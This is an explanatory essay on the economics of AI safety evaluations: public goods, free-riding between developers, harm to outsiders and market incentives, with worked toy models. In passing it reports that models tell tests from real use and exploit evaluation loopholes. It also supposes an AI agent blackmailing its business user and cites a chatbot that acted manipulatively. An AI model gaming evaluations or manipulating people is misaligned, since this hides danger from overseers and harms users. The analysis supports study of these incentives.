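# Private returns and public benefits of AI safety evaluations

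## What an AI evaluation produces and who can benefit from it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, run evaluations while building a model and again before releasing it. Universities, government institutes and specialist testing organisations also run them. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models.

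Evaluations cost money because someone has to write the tasks, build the software that sets and marks them, and pay for the computing time. When a developer pays, other people may share the benefit. According to one economic argument, developers recover the cost of tests of skill because they can train their models towards a higher score, but tests for danger mostly benefit rivals and the public, so each developer waits for somebody else to pay for them. Judging this argument requires a few terms from the economics of public goods and a clear idea of what a developer gets from the evaluations it pays for.

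### Tests of skill and tests for danger

A capability benchmark measures useful skills, such as coding or mathematics. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released in 2023, is a well-known example. Each task gives the model the code of an open-source Python project and a real report of a bug or missing feature, and the model must change the code to resolve the report. The grader then runs the project's own automated tests to check whether the change works without breaking anything else.

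A safety evaluation is meant to test whether a model could cause harm, either through people misusing it or through its own conduct. Part of CyberSecEval, which Meta published in December 2023, consists of requests for help with cyberattacks. The score for that part is how often the model complies, so a higher score is worse.

Capability evaluations and safety evaluations overlap, and they differ in the purpose of the person running the test. A model that can find flaws in software is useful both to the people who defend that software and to the people who attack it, and the same tasks could serve as a capability benchmark for one team and a safety evaluation for another. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes a similar overlap in safety work generally, where some safety measures also advance what models can do and others need advanced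 models to work.

### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is non-rival and not excludable. A good is non-rival when one person can use it without leaving less for another, and excludable when its owner can withhold it from people who do not pay. Paul Samuelson based his theory of public goods on non-rivalry in his 1954 paper, *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. A year later he gave bread as an example of a rival good and national defence as an example of a non-rival one, as Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*. Richard Musgrave was the first to combine the two tests, in 1969, as Desmarais-Tremblay shows in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*.

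A good can have one of these properties without the other. Ocean fish stocks are rival, but it is hard to keep fishing fleets away from them. Publishers can restrict academic journals to subscribers, even though journals are non-rival. Blomquist and colleagues use both examples, and reserve "public good" for things like a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Much of what evaluations produce resembles academic journals.

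Free-riding means spending less on a shared good because others will supply it. Cowen, in *Public Goods*, gives the example of a fireworks show that people can watch from their own windows. The organiser cannot charge them, so the show may never happen even if everyone would enjoy it. Musgrave worked out the logic in a 1939 footnote. If many people pay for a service, one person who pays less barely changes the total, and the others have no reason to retaliate. When everyone reasons this way, the service shrinks. The argument depends on there being many payers, so it applies less strongly to the handful of leading AI developers, who would easily notice if one of them stopped contributing to a shared test.

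How much of a non-rival good should there be? For an ordinary good, each buyer keeps buying until one more unit is worth only its price. A unit of a non-rival good serves everyone at once, so its worth is the total of what it is worth to each person. Samuelson's condition follows. Supply is at the right level when the marginal benefits of all users (what one more unit is worth to each of them), added up, equal the marginal cost of that unit:

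MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Usher (2006), in *Should the Samuelson Rule Be Modified to Account for the Marginal Cost*, derives the Samuelson rule for the simplest case, an economy of N identical people. Each person's wellbeing depends on private consumption x, hours of work L and the public good G. Together they earn NwL, where w is the wage, and spend it on private consumption and on the public good, which costs P per unit, so Nx + PG = NwL. If a planner chooses x, L and G to make people as well off as possible, then N(u_G/u_x) = P, where u_G/u_x is the amount of private consumption one person would give up for one more unit of the public good. The total that all N people would give up for that unit should therefore equal its cost.

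Suppose a fireworks show costs 1,000 dollars and each of 200 households values it at 10 dollars. The show is worth 2,000 dollars in total, so it should go ahead, but no household would come close to paying for it alone.

The condition defines the efficient amount of a public good but not how to achieve it. Usher stresses that Samuelson derived it for an all-powerful, all-knowing and benevolent planner who can assign resources directly. A real government has to raise taxes, which distort people's choices, so a public project should return somewhat more than its direct cost. The government also has to find out what the good is worth to each person. Hammond explains that Samuelson thought people would hide their true valuations in the hope that others would pay. A developer asked to value a shared safety test would have the same reason to name a low figure.

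Pure public goods are also rare, and AI evaluations, like most goods, have both public and private benefits. The economist Stephen Enke objected in 1955 that roads, hospitals and libraries get worse when too many people use them, and Samuelson agreed that most real cases mix the public and the private. James Buchanan, in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, calls the orthodox definition "highly restrictive".

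### Why information is hard to sell

Most of what an evaluation produces is information. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why private firms produce too little of it. Passing information on costs next to nothing, so it is efficient to give it free to everyone who can use it, but that leaves no reward for whoever paid to find it out. Selling it does not work well because any buyer can copy the information and undercut the seller. Patents help only in part, because using information productively tends to reveal some of it and staff who change employers take knowledge with them.

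Arrow also noted that buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A developer that wanted to sell a finding such as "models trained in this way will help with this kind of attack" would reveal most of it in the sales pitch.

In his example, elaborate trials show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal for that property is using the result. So is another inventor who reads about it and decides to examine chemically related metals, and so, indirectly, is anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No patent law could trace all these uses and collect payment for them. Similarly, a published finding that one AI model gives dangerous help could lead other developers to check their own models.

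Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy will underinvest in research because research is risky, because a firm can capture only part of the value of what it discovers, and because one discovery can serve any number of users. He expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose results are useful only as a starting point for more research. The more completely a firm can keep its information to itself, the stronger its incentive to do research, but the less use everyone else gets from that information.

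The one dependable way for a firm to profit from information without selling it, which Arrow mentions, is to keep it inside the firm and use it to raise the firm's own profits. A developer can do this more easily with a coding benchmark than with a test for danger.

### The test, the result and the protection

A developer that pays for an evaluation gets up to three things, and they differ in who else can enjoy them.

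One product of an AI evaluation is the test itself, meaning the tasks, the grader and the software that runs them. The test is largely non-rival because its files are easy to copy, though each run uses computing time and sometimes the hours of expert staff. Publishing the tasks also gradually makes the test less useful, as developers train their models towards them. The owner can withhold the test entirely, or can hide the tasks from developers as a held-out set while someone else uses them to test the developers' models.

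An evaluation also produces a result for a specific model. This result is fully non-rival because any number of people can know a score. The developer can keep it secret, but acting on it tends to reveal it. If a company suddenly blocks a whole class of questions, attentive rivals can infer something about what its tests found.

The protection comes only if someone acts on the result, perhaps by adding safeguards, delaying a release or warning the people at risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out, from tests before release, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This protection is non-rival, because protecting one person from an attack does not leave others less safe. No one can withhold it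 from people who did not pay, since the company cannot know who the victims would have been. It is also the least certain of the three, because the report finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go undetected, and that most risk management by developers remains voluntary.

The benefit of a capability benchmark is a better product, just as the benefit of a safety evaluation is protection. The table traces the consequences of a coding benchmark and a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, assuming a developer paid for each.

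| | Coding benchmark | Test of help with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| The test itself | The developer can measure and improve its own model. Rivals can do the same if it publishes the test. | The developer can look for danger in its own model. Rivals save the cost of writing such a test if it publishes this one. |
| The result for one model | The developer learns where the model fails and can advertise a good score. Customers can compare models. | The developer learns whether the model needs safeguards. If the result gets out, rivals have a reason to check similar models and possible victims have a warning. |
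| What follows if someone acts on the result | A better coding model, which the developer sells. Customers gain whatever the model is worth to them above its price. | Fewer successful attacks. Possible victims gain without paying, and the developer avoids some blame and lost business. |

### Both kinds of test are non-rival

Safety evaluations and capability benchmarks are equally non-rival, and both are excludable for as long as the developer keeps them secret, so the table does not support calling the first public goods and the second private ones. A coding benchmark's files are as easy to copy as those of a cyberattack test, and once the developer publishes the benchmark, every rival can use it to improve a competing model.

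The economic argument depends on a difference in private return between safety evaluations and capability benchmarks. Private return is the part of an evaluation's value that the developer paying for it can keep, and spillover is the part that reaches others who did not pay. Every invention has some of each. *Public Goods*, a University of Hawaii textbook chapter, estimates that spillover is perhaps a third or a half of the total benefit to society from new inventions, and treats a public good as the extreme case in which the inventor can expect to keep nothing. Evaluations fall somewhere on this scale, and the claim to examine is that safety evaluations are much closer to the extreme than capability benchmarks are.

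The main reason to think so is in the last row of the table. A developer can charge for the better model it gets by acting on a coding score, but not for the attacks it prevents by acting on a cyberattack result. Blomquist and colleagues argue more broadly that companies pay the costs of safety measures themselves and cannot "fully capture" the benefits. Their argument is about AI safety as a whole and rests on theory, not measurement. It also leaves open how much of the benefit companies do capture. That share could be half the value of their safety testing or a hundredth of it, and a developer that keeps half might still pay for nearly all the testing anyone could want.

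### Benefit to rivals and harm to outsiders

Two groups can gain from a developer's safety testing without paying for it. Rival developers may learn from the test or its result, which is called spillover within the industry. People outside the industry, such as a hospital whose network an attacker would have shut down, gain because the testing prevents damage to them. Damage to others that the developer does not pay for is called outside harm. d'Arge and Hunt give the example of a car buyer, who does not usually consider the exhaust fumes, traffic and accidents that affect everyone else.

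Economists call both of these effects externalities, and it is easy to run them together. Samuelson's condition helps to separate them. Let c be the cost of one more unit of safety testing, b₁ what that unit is worth to the developer paying for it, b₂ to bₙ what it is worth to each of the rivals, and h the outside harm that it prevents. Suppose that each further unit of testing does less good than the one before. Then:

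- a developer acting alone stops testing when b₁ = c;
- developers acting together, and thinking only of themselves, stop when b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c;
- testing reaches the level that is best for everyone when b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + h = c.

The gap between the first level and the second is the shortfall from free-riding. If one developer's testing tells the others little about their own models, then b₂ to bₙ are close to zero and this gap nearly closes. The gap between the second level and the third comes from outside harm, and it can be wide even when the first gap is zero. A single AI developer with no rivals to free-ride on would still have too little reason to protect the hospital. If there were many developers and the law made each pay in full for any damage its own model did, each would have enough reason to protect the hospital but might still hold back on a shared test in the hope that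 another would build it first.

The two shortfalls therefore call for different remedies. Developers can deal with free-riding among themselves by splitting the cost of a test that all of them would use. Such an arrangement does nothing for outsiders, whose losses the members don't bear, and the members could even agree to test less. Reducing harm to outsiders requires a measure that makes developers take it into account, such as legal liability, a tax or a testing requirement. Public money could in principle reduce both shortfalls, at the extra cost that Usher attaches to taxation. Some remedies for one shortfall can make the other worse. If developers could keep their safety tests secret and charge for them, they would have more reason to build them, but some rivals would go without and release less thoroughly tested models.

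The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes a related distinction between cases in which people must contribute resources to something shared and cases in which they must refrain from doing damage, as with pollution. Paying towards a shared cyberattack test is a contribution, and withholding a model that has done badly on it is restraint. A developer can pay its full share of the test and still release such a model.

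## The free-riding view: safety testing falls short because others share its benefits

On the free-riding view, developers spend too little on safety testing because each pays the full cost of its tests but shares the benefit with competitors. Competitors can copy a test or learn from its result, and they may also gain if it makes the public trust AI a little more. Most writers who make this case are discussing safety research as a whole, of which evaluation is only one part.

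### How rivals could gain

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the fullest version of this argument. He argues that AI companies, left to the market, would take too little care, partly because they pay for safety research up front and its results spread to others. Economists find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets, and most of what safety research produces is intangible. Much safety work makes small improvements to established techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Exploratory research typically spills over more, and Trout thinks safety still needs a great deal of it. He dates the science of testing AI models for dangerous abilities to a January 2024 paper. He strongly suspects that companies do too little exploratory research, but he does not measure the shortfall.

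Upfront costs can lead to too little testing even without spillovers, because a test costs the same to design however many customers a developer has. Suppose a test costs 10 million dollars to design and saves a developer 1 dollar per customer. A single company with 20 million customers would design it. If five companies split those customers equally, each would save only 4 million dollars, so none would design it alone, although one test could serve all five. Spillovers make this worse, because a company that waits may get the test for free.

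The benefits of training data can spill over in the same way. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) describes the safety of AI systems as a public good. Data that makes models safer, such as records of which answers people judge harmless, is often very expensive to collect, so developers have an incentive to free-ride on data that others collect. The paper proposes that a public body pay for such data and publish it.

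Chan and colleagues' argument combines free-riding with a separate problem of competition and harm to outsiders. A safe model mostly benefits its users and the general public, which gives rival developers nothing to free-ride on. Rivals can free-ride only if they can get the data, which a developer can keep secret. The second problem arises because, they say, developers cut corners on safety to win market share. Their example is Microsoft, the first major company to put a chatbot into its search engine, whose chatbot then behaved aggressively and manipulatively. They add that their claim depends on how customers respond to unsafe products, which they think needs more study.

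AI developers also share a reputation for safety. When a model fails at a coding task, the customer can try a competitor's model and see whether it does better. But if an AI agent blackmails the business that uses it, a competitor cannot easily show that its own agent would never do the same, because such failures are rare. The business may then give up on AI agents altogether. A developer that prevents the failure therefore helps its rivals keep customers too, and gets only part of the benefit.

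If this view is right, developers should be willing to publish their safety research, because a safer rival protects them too, while keeping their capability research secret. They would still do too little safety research. The reasoning applies best to rare and serious failures. It applies less well to needless refusals, because customers can easily see when one model refuses a harmless request that another answers, and a developer that fixes such refusals wins customers just as it would by improving the model's coding.

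Trout finds a precedent in nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a public and regulatory backlash hurt the whole American industry, and plant owners came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging details began to come out, other plant owners pressed for a settlement. The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure to improve them. Trout expects AI companies to face a similar risk, and warns that the "carelessness of one AI developer could devastate the entire industry".

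The nuclear case is good evidence that companies lose from each other's accidents, but weaker evidence that they will keep free-riding, because the plant owners eventually organised to police one another. However, they did so only after a disaster, and with a federal regulator that could revoke a licence.

As evidence that AI companies neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should get more or much more priority. Both suggest that companies spend too little, but neither explains why. Companies would behave the same way whether they were free-riding, racing each other, or ignoring harm to outsiders. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which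 sells insurance for AI products, though the company did not fund his article.

Free-riding may not be limited to safety testing. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), private companies have too little reason to invest in frontier benchmarks in general, because researchers, regulators and customers share the benefits.

### Four developers and one shared benefit

Both shortfalls can be calculated in a small model. Suppose four identical developers spend a total of X on safety evaluation, and it makes no difference which of them spends it. Each developer gains 2√X, for example because fewer accidents damage its business. People outside the industry gain 8√X because fewer attacks and accidents reach them. Society therefore gains 4 × 2√X + 8√X = 16√X. Each further unit of spending does less good than the one before, and doubling the benefit takes four times the spending.

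A developer acting alone compares its own gain with its own cost. One more unit of spending costs 1 and raises its gain by about 1/√X, the derivative of 2√X, so it stops at X = 1, where the two are equal. If the others have already spent 1 unit between them, it spends nothing.

If the four developers decide together and consider only the benefits to their group, they count their joint gain of 8√X. One more unit adds 4/√X to that gain, so they stop when 4/√X = 1, at X = 16.

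To do what is best for everyone, they would also count outsiders' gains. One more unit then adds 8/√X, and the best total is X = 64.

| Who decides | Total spending | Gain to the four developers | Gain to outsiders | Society's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | 1 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| The four developers together | 16 | 32 | 32 | 48 |
| Someone acting for everyone | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

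Free-riding accounts for the gap between 1 and 16, and outside harm accounts for the gap between 16 and 64. Sharing costs would raise testing from 1 to 16 and leave every developer better off, but developers would not voluntarily raise it to 64, because they would then spend everything they gained.

The outside-harm gap is larger in units of spending, but closing the free-riding gap does more good because the first units of testing are the most valuable. Closing the free-riding gap raises society's gain after costs from 15 to 48, and closing the outside-harm gap then adds only 16. That ranking depends on the numbers. If outsiders gained 32√X instead of 8√X, the best total would be 400, while the developers' own totals would stay at 1 and 16. Nobody has measured these quantities for real developers, so the model shows how the two shortfalls work but not how large they are.

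Adding more developers would not increase testing. Suppose four more join, each also gaining 2√X. Each developer still stops when 1/√X = 1, so the total stays at 1 and each can pay an eighth of it instead of a quarter. But the total that would be best for the developers together rises from 16 to 64, because eight developers now benefit, and the total that would be best for everyone rises from 64 to 144.

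Newcomers might also take customers from the existing developers. If the eight divide the original 8√X, each gains √X and spending falls to 0.25. A single developer that kept all 8√X would spend 16.

In this model each developer decides only once, which exaggerates the problem, because the few leading developers deal with each other year after year. Suppose each has agreed to spend 4 units a year on safety testing, so that each gains 8 and keeps 4 after costs. A developer that stopped paying would keep about 6.9 that year, because the other three would still spend 12 in total. If they responded by going back to acting alone, it would keep only 1.75 in each later year. It would gain 2.9 once and lose 2.25 every year afterwards, so a developer that cares about the next few years should keep paying. The agreement can last this way only if developers can see what the others spend.

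### What happens when contributors have budgets

Economists have studied similar models since at least the 1970s. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) studied voluntary contributions to a public good. They found that, under very weak assumptions, there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning a set of contributions that nobody wants to change given what the others contribute. They also found that moving a little wealth between contributors doesn't change the total amount of the public good.

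Suppose two developers have 60 units of money each, and each wants total spending on shared testing to equal half the sum of its own money and the other's contribution. Each therefore contributes 20, and the total of 40 is half of 60 + 20. Now an investor moves 10 units from one developer to the other, leaving them with 50 and 70. The poorer developer contributes 10, the richer one contributes 30, and the total is still 40, which is half of 50 + 30 and half of 70 + 10. If the investor moves 25 units instead, the poorer developer has 35 and contributes nothing, and the richer one contributes half of its 85. The total rises to 42.5, so the distribution of money affects total spending on testing once it changes who contributes.

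Bergstrom, Blume and Varian also analysed how far government provision crowds out private contributions. In the four-developer model, if a public institute spent half a unit on the same testing, total spending would stay at 1, because the developers would cut their own total from 1 to 0.5. If the institute spent 10, the developers would spend nothing and the total would be 10.

In Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model, a household with more money usually wants more of a shared good, but a company in the four-developer model should run any test that pays for itself, however rich it is, as long as it can borrow. The total in the four-developer model is always 1, but any division of that 1 among the developers is an equilibrium, including one in which a single developer pays for everything. According to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019), a review of the research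 that followed, the equilibrium is unique only if demand for the public good rises with wealth. The four-developer model therefore doesn't determine who pays, and the developers would have to settle that by bargaining.

There is also reason to doubt that people behave as such models predict. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in models of this kind the share of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Yet many people give to charity, and he concluded that the models have "little, if any, predictive power" unless they include motives other than concern for the total amount given. A developer may similarly test for reasons unrelated to the industry's total testing, such as fear of a lawsuit or pressure from its own staff.

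### When a rival's gain is a loss

Each developer in the four-developer model gains as much from a rival's spending as from its own, and never loses when a rival does better. Competitors usually do lose. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, studied two companies that do research to cut their production costs and then compete to sell the same product. Company i starts with a unit cost of A, does an amount of research xᵢ, and also benefits from a fraction β of its rival's research xⱼ. Its unit cost becomes:

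A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

The price falls as the two companies sell more, following a − bQ, where Q is the total they sell, and research costs γx²/2, so each further unit of it is dearer. Once both companies have chosen their research, company i sells:

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The last term is the effect of the rival's research, and its sign depends on β. The rival's research lowers company i's costs by βxⱼ, but it also lowers the rival's own costs by xⱼ, which makes the rival a stronger competitor. On balance, company i gains when β is above 0.5 and loses when it is below 0.5.

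If most research spills over, the two companies do more of it when they decide together, because a company acting alone ignores how its research helps its rival. If little spills over, deciding together leads them to do less, since they then take into account the harm each one's research does to the other. The table gives each company's research when a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4, values chosen only for illustration.

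| Fraction that spills over (β) | Deciding alone | Deciding research together | Deciding research and output together | Best for companies and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 14.1 | 37.8 |

Research falls short of the best level in every case, even when the companies cooperate, because customers get some of the benefit. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected their original ranking for low spillovers in an erratum under the same title. In the corrected ranking, when spillovers are low (β of 0.4 or less), companies acting alone come closer to the best level of research than any other private arrangement.

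Their model may not fit safety testing well. Its research makes a product cheaper, and they counted only the gains of the companies and their customers, so the shortfall in the table doesn't reflect harm to anyone else. They also called their analysis "very partial". Whether a rival's gain in safety could be a developer's loss depends on whether safety wins customers. If businesses choose an AI model partly because it is safe, a developer that publishes a good safety test helps its competitors catch up, and an agreement to share tests could reduce the total spent on them. If customers cannot tell which models are safer, or don't care, a developer loses nothing when a rival becomes safer, and the four-developer model is a better guide.

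The amount that spills over also varies. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect generic research to spill over more than specific, applied development, and expect members of a research agreement to learn more from each other than outsiders do. By this reasoning, a general method for testing whether AI models help with cyberattacks should spill over more than a check of whether one company's filter blocks a particular list of requests.

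To allow for this in the four-developer model, suppose a fraction s of each developer's spending helps each of the others, so a developer's effective testing is its own spending plus s times what the others spend. Each developer gains twice the square root of its effective testing, and outsiders gain the same amount from each developer's testing. When s = 1, this is the original model.

| Fraction useful to each rival (s) | Total when each decides alone | Total when the four decide together | Best total for everyone |
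|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 25.6 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

As s falls, the gap from free-riding narrows, and at s = 0 it disappears. The gap from outside harm remains, because the best total for everyone is always four times what the developers would choose together, whether or not they learn from each other.

Total spending by developers acting alone also rises from 1 to 4 as s falls, but this doesn't make anyone safer, because each developer's effective testing is exactly 1 in every row. Four developers that learn nothing from each other have to spend four times as much as four that share everything to get the same protection. A low total therefore doesn't by itself show that developers are free-riding, because they may also be avoiding duplicate work.

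### When one developer has more at stake

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups can often supply a shared good because one member gains enough to pay for it alone. The largest member then bears a disproportionate share of the cost, and smaller members benefit from its spending.

Suppose the four developers together still gain 8√X, but one of them gains 5√X and the other three gain √X each. The large developer spends until 2.5/√X = 1, which gives a total of 6.25. Each small developer would spend only 0.25 on its own, so it spends nothing. The large developer gains 6.25 after costs, and each small developer gains 2.5 for free.

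In this case, three of the four developers spend nothing on testing and free-ride on the fourth, yet total spending is more than six times what four equal developers would spend. Spending is still well below 16, the best total for the developers together, and 64, the best total for everyone. Whether the leading AI developers resemble the equal group or the unequal one depends on how much each would lose from an accident, including one at another company. A developer with most of the customers would lose more if the public turned against AI.

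### When the most or the least careful developer matters

We have assumed so far that a unit of spending by one developer can replace a unit of spending by another, which is reasonable for some kinds of testing but not all. Economists distinguish two other cases. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when several families each maintain one section of a flood wall. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure.

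The AI industry's reputation is partly a weakest-link good. If one developer's model causes a disaster, the care taken by the other three may do little to protect that reputation. Suppose the benefit depends on m, the amount that the least careful developer spends, and replace X with 4m. Each developer then gains 2√(4m), or 4√m. A developer that spent less than the others would reduce its own protection along with theirs. As long as the others do the same, each developer therefore gains by raising its spending until 2/√m = 1, at m = 4. Total spending is then 16, the amount the four would choose together, so there is no free-riding.

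This outcome is not guaranteed, because it requires developers to be confident that the others will test properly. Nobody gains from spending more than the least careful developer, so any lower level that all four match is also an equilibrium, even zero. The outcome also depends on each developer's stake. If one developer gains 5√X and the other three gain √X, the small developers stop at m = 1, and the large one gains nothing by spending more on its own. Total spending is then at most 4, less than the 6.25 that the large developer would spend by itself if its spending could make up for theirs.

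This complicates Trout's argument about shared reputation. He thinks developers will cut corners because competitors bear most of the cost of a disaster, but in the weakest-link model a careless developer with an equal stake loses as much as each of the others and so has enough reason to take care. His conclusion holds only if the careless developer has less to lose, and he describes companies like that. Many AI developers are startups that lose a lot of money and may not survive if they grow too slowly, so they probably worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster.

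New developers also raise the chance that someone releases a dangerous model, even if all of them mean well. Trout cites the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a mistake to become more likely as more people can each make it independently. If each developer has a 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous model and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with four developers and 34% with eight.

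Designing a test is closer to a best-shot good. Once one developer has published a good test of whether models help with cyberattacks, a weaker test of the same thing adds little. In the four-developer model, the total is again 1, but one developer has to pay all of it because partial contributions by several developers add nothing. That developer keeps 1 after costs and the others keep 2 each, so each would rather someone else paid.

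Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that free-riding would be least severe for weakest-link goods and most severe for best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. They also noted that people generally free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. Their subjects were not companies, though, and a company that answers to investors may be less generous.

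AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, was more hopeful about best-shot goods. It considered governments developing highly advanced AI and used a classification by the economist Scott Barrett to put the technical work of making such AI safe in the same category as defending the Earth against asteroids. One country may gain enough from asteroid defence to pay for all of it. AI Impacts thought that some government would probably make a substantial attempt at the safety work too, provided that countries were not racing to develop the AI.

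These views are compatible. One party will produce a best-shot good if its own gain exceeds the whole cost. Otherwise, the good may not get made. A government that protects its whole population meets this condition much more easily than a company does. The test that costs 10 million dollars to design and saves 1 dollar per customer would get made if any one developer had 12 million customers, and every other developer could then use it for free. If there were five developers with 4 million customers each, somebody would have to organise them to share the cost.

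Rivals can free-ride on the design of a safety test more easily than on running it. When one developer runs the test on its own model, the others still have to pay for the computing time and staff to run it on each new model they release.

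## The private-returns view: developers gain enough from safety testing to pay for it

A developer that finds a dangerous fault before it releases a model may avoid an accident, a lawsuit or a lost contract. The private-returns view holds that these gains are large enough for developers to pay for safety testing themselves, even if rivals get some of the benefit. A developer only needs to gain enough from each further test to cover its cost.

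### What a developer can keep

The most direct return is fewer costly incidents. A developer that catches a fault before release pays for extra training or a new filter. If customers find the fault first, the developer pays for the same repairs in a hurry, and may also owe refunds and lose business. Testing lets the developer avoid these extra costs whether or not a rival learns from the same test.

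Safety testing can also bring in sales. A bank that wants an AI model to answer its customers may ask for evidence that the model won't give them reckless advice. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that commercial demand already supports services that check models for a narrow range of risks, while broader safety evaluations depend on grants and government backing. This demand rewards safety only when buyers can recognise it. In the economic models Trout reviews, companies tend to take less care when customers can see less of a product's safety. When customers can see it and the competing products are close substitutes, companies may compete by improving safety, and may even spend too much on it.

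These pressures work when the victim is a customer, but an outsider, such as a hospital that attackers shut down, may have no business to take elsewhere. In such cases the developer's private return from testing comes mostly from avoiding liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth 1 billion dollars could cause 10 billion dollars of damage. A test that lowers the chance of that damage by one percentage point is worth 100 million dollars to the possible victims but only 10 million to the developer. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

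Testing can also be a condition of selling a model at all, where the law requires it.

The remaining return is the skill developers gain by testing. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that a company's research produces new findings and also builds the company's ability to recognise, understand and use what others have found. Spillovers can therefore encourage research, because the more there is to learn from others, the more a company gains from being good at learning. A developer whose staff have never built a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks may not notice the weaknesses in a rival's published test, or know how to adapt it to another model.

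### A market in which safety pays

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety a market would supply when one developer sells access to its model to several competing firms. In the example, travel agencies use an AI chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency is fined or loses reputation as a result.

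Both the developer and the agencies can reduce mistakes by paying for safety training, which means collecting examples and training the model on them. Safety training differs from testing, but the two overlap because one source of examples Tsoy lists is red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Events happen in four steps:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
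2. It bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Everyone anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the steps in reverse. In step 4, an agency's cost per sale is a + b/Sʳ, where S is the total safety training behind its chatbot, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the size of the accident costs, and r is how quickly training reduces them. An agency with lower costs sells more and earns more.

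In step 3, S = k + nᵗ, where k is the agency's own training and n is the developer's. The exponent t lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general examples fit an agency's business less well than the agency's own. The agency adds training until rAb/Sʳ⁺¹ = λ, where A is the profit it gains per unit reduction in its cost per sale and λ is the price of a unit of training. This condition fixes S, so the agency reduces k by as much as nᵗ rises, and does no training once nᵗ reaches that total.

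Part of an agency's gain from lower costs is profit it takes from rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's total. Competing agencies therefore train beyond the level that would maximise the industry's profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to four agencies, with r = 1. Similarity runs from 0 (the agencies' services have nothing in common) to 1 (the services are identical). Training levels are scaled so that 1 is the level that maximises industry profit in each row.

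| Similarity of the agencies' services | Best for industry profit | What competing agencies choose | Best for the industry and its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.64 |

At a similarity of 0.5, half of an agency's gain comes from its rivals' profits, and at 0.8, two-thirds does. In the second row, competition pushes agencies past the level that is best even when customers' gains are counted. The last column includes what customers gain from buying the service, but not any harm to them from accidents.

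In step 2, the developer and each agency split the agency's gains from using the model according to their bargaining power. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so they pay a higher fee for it, and the developer profits from safety even though it pays nothing for accidents.

However, the fees don't cover the full value of training to the agencies. Suppose there are four agencies, each of which pays a subscription and has the same bargaining power as the developer. If a little more training would save each agency 1 unit of money, it is worth 4 to the agencies together, but the developer collects only 2. The developer therefore stops training too early, and with t = 0.5 it does a quarter of the training that would maximise industry profit. The agencies would together pay for more training, but each negotiates its own fee after the developer has decided how much to train.

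Travellers might not notice, because agencies that train their chatbots themselves make up the difference. This is wasteful, because four agencies each pay for training that the developer could have done once. If there are enough agencies, the developer does all the training, and its choice determines how safe the chatbots are. The developer still keeps only part of the value, but competition makes the agencies value safety more than the industry as a whole does. With equal bargaining power and a similarity of 0.5, these two effects cancel exactly.

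Tsoy also considers a law that makes the developer pay for some of the accidents. If the law only moves costs from the agencies to the developer, safety stays the same, because the developer recovers the money through higher fees.

This is a good argument that ordinary commerce can pay for a lot of safety, but it does not refute the free-riding view, which is about developers who use each other's tests. The main model has only one developer. Tsoy also sketches a market with several developers and concludes that fees would fall while safety training stayed the same, provided that clients find it costly to switch. But in that sketch each developer's training helps only its own clients, so rivals have nothing to free-ride on.

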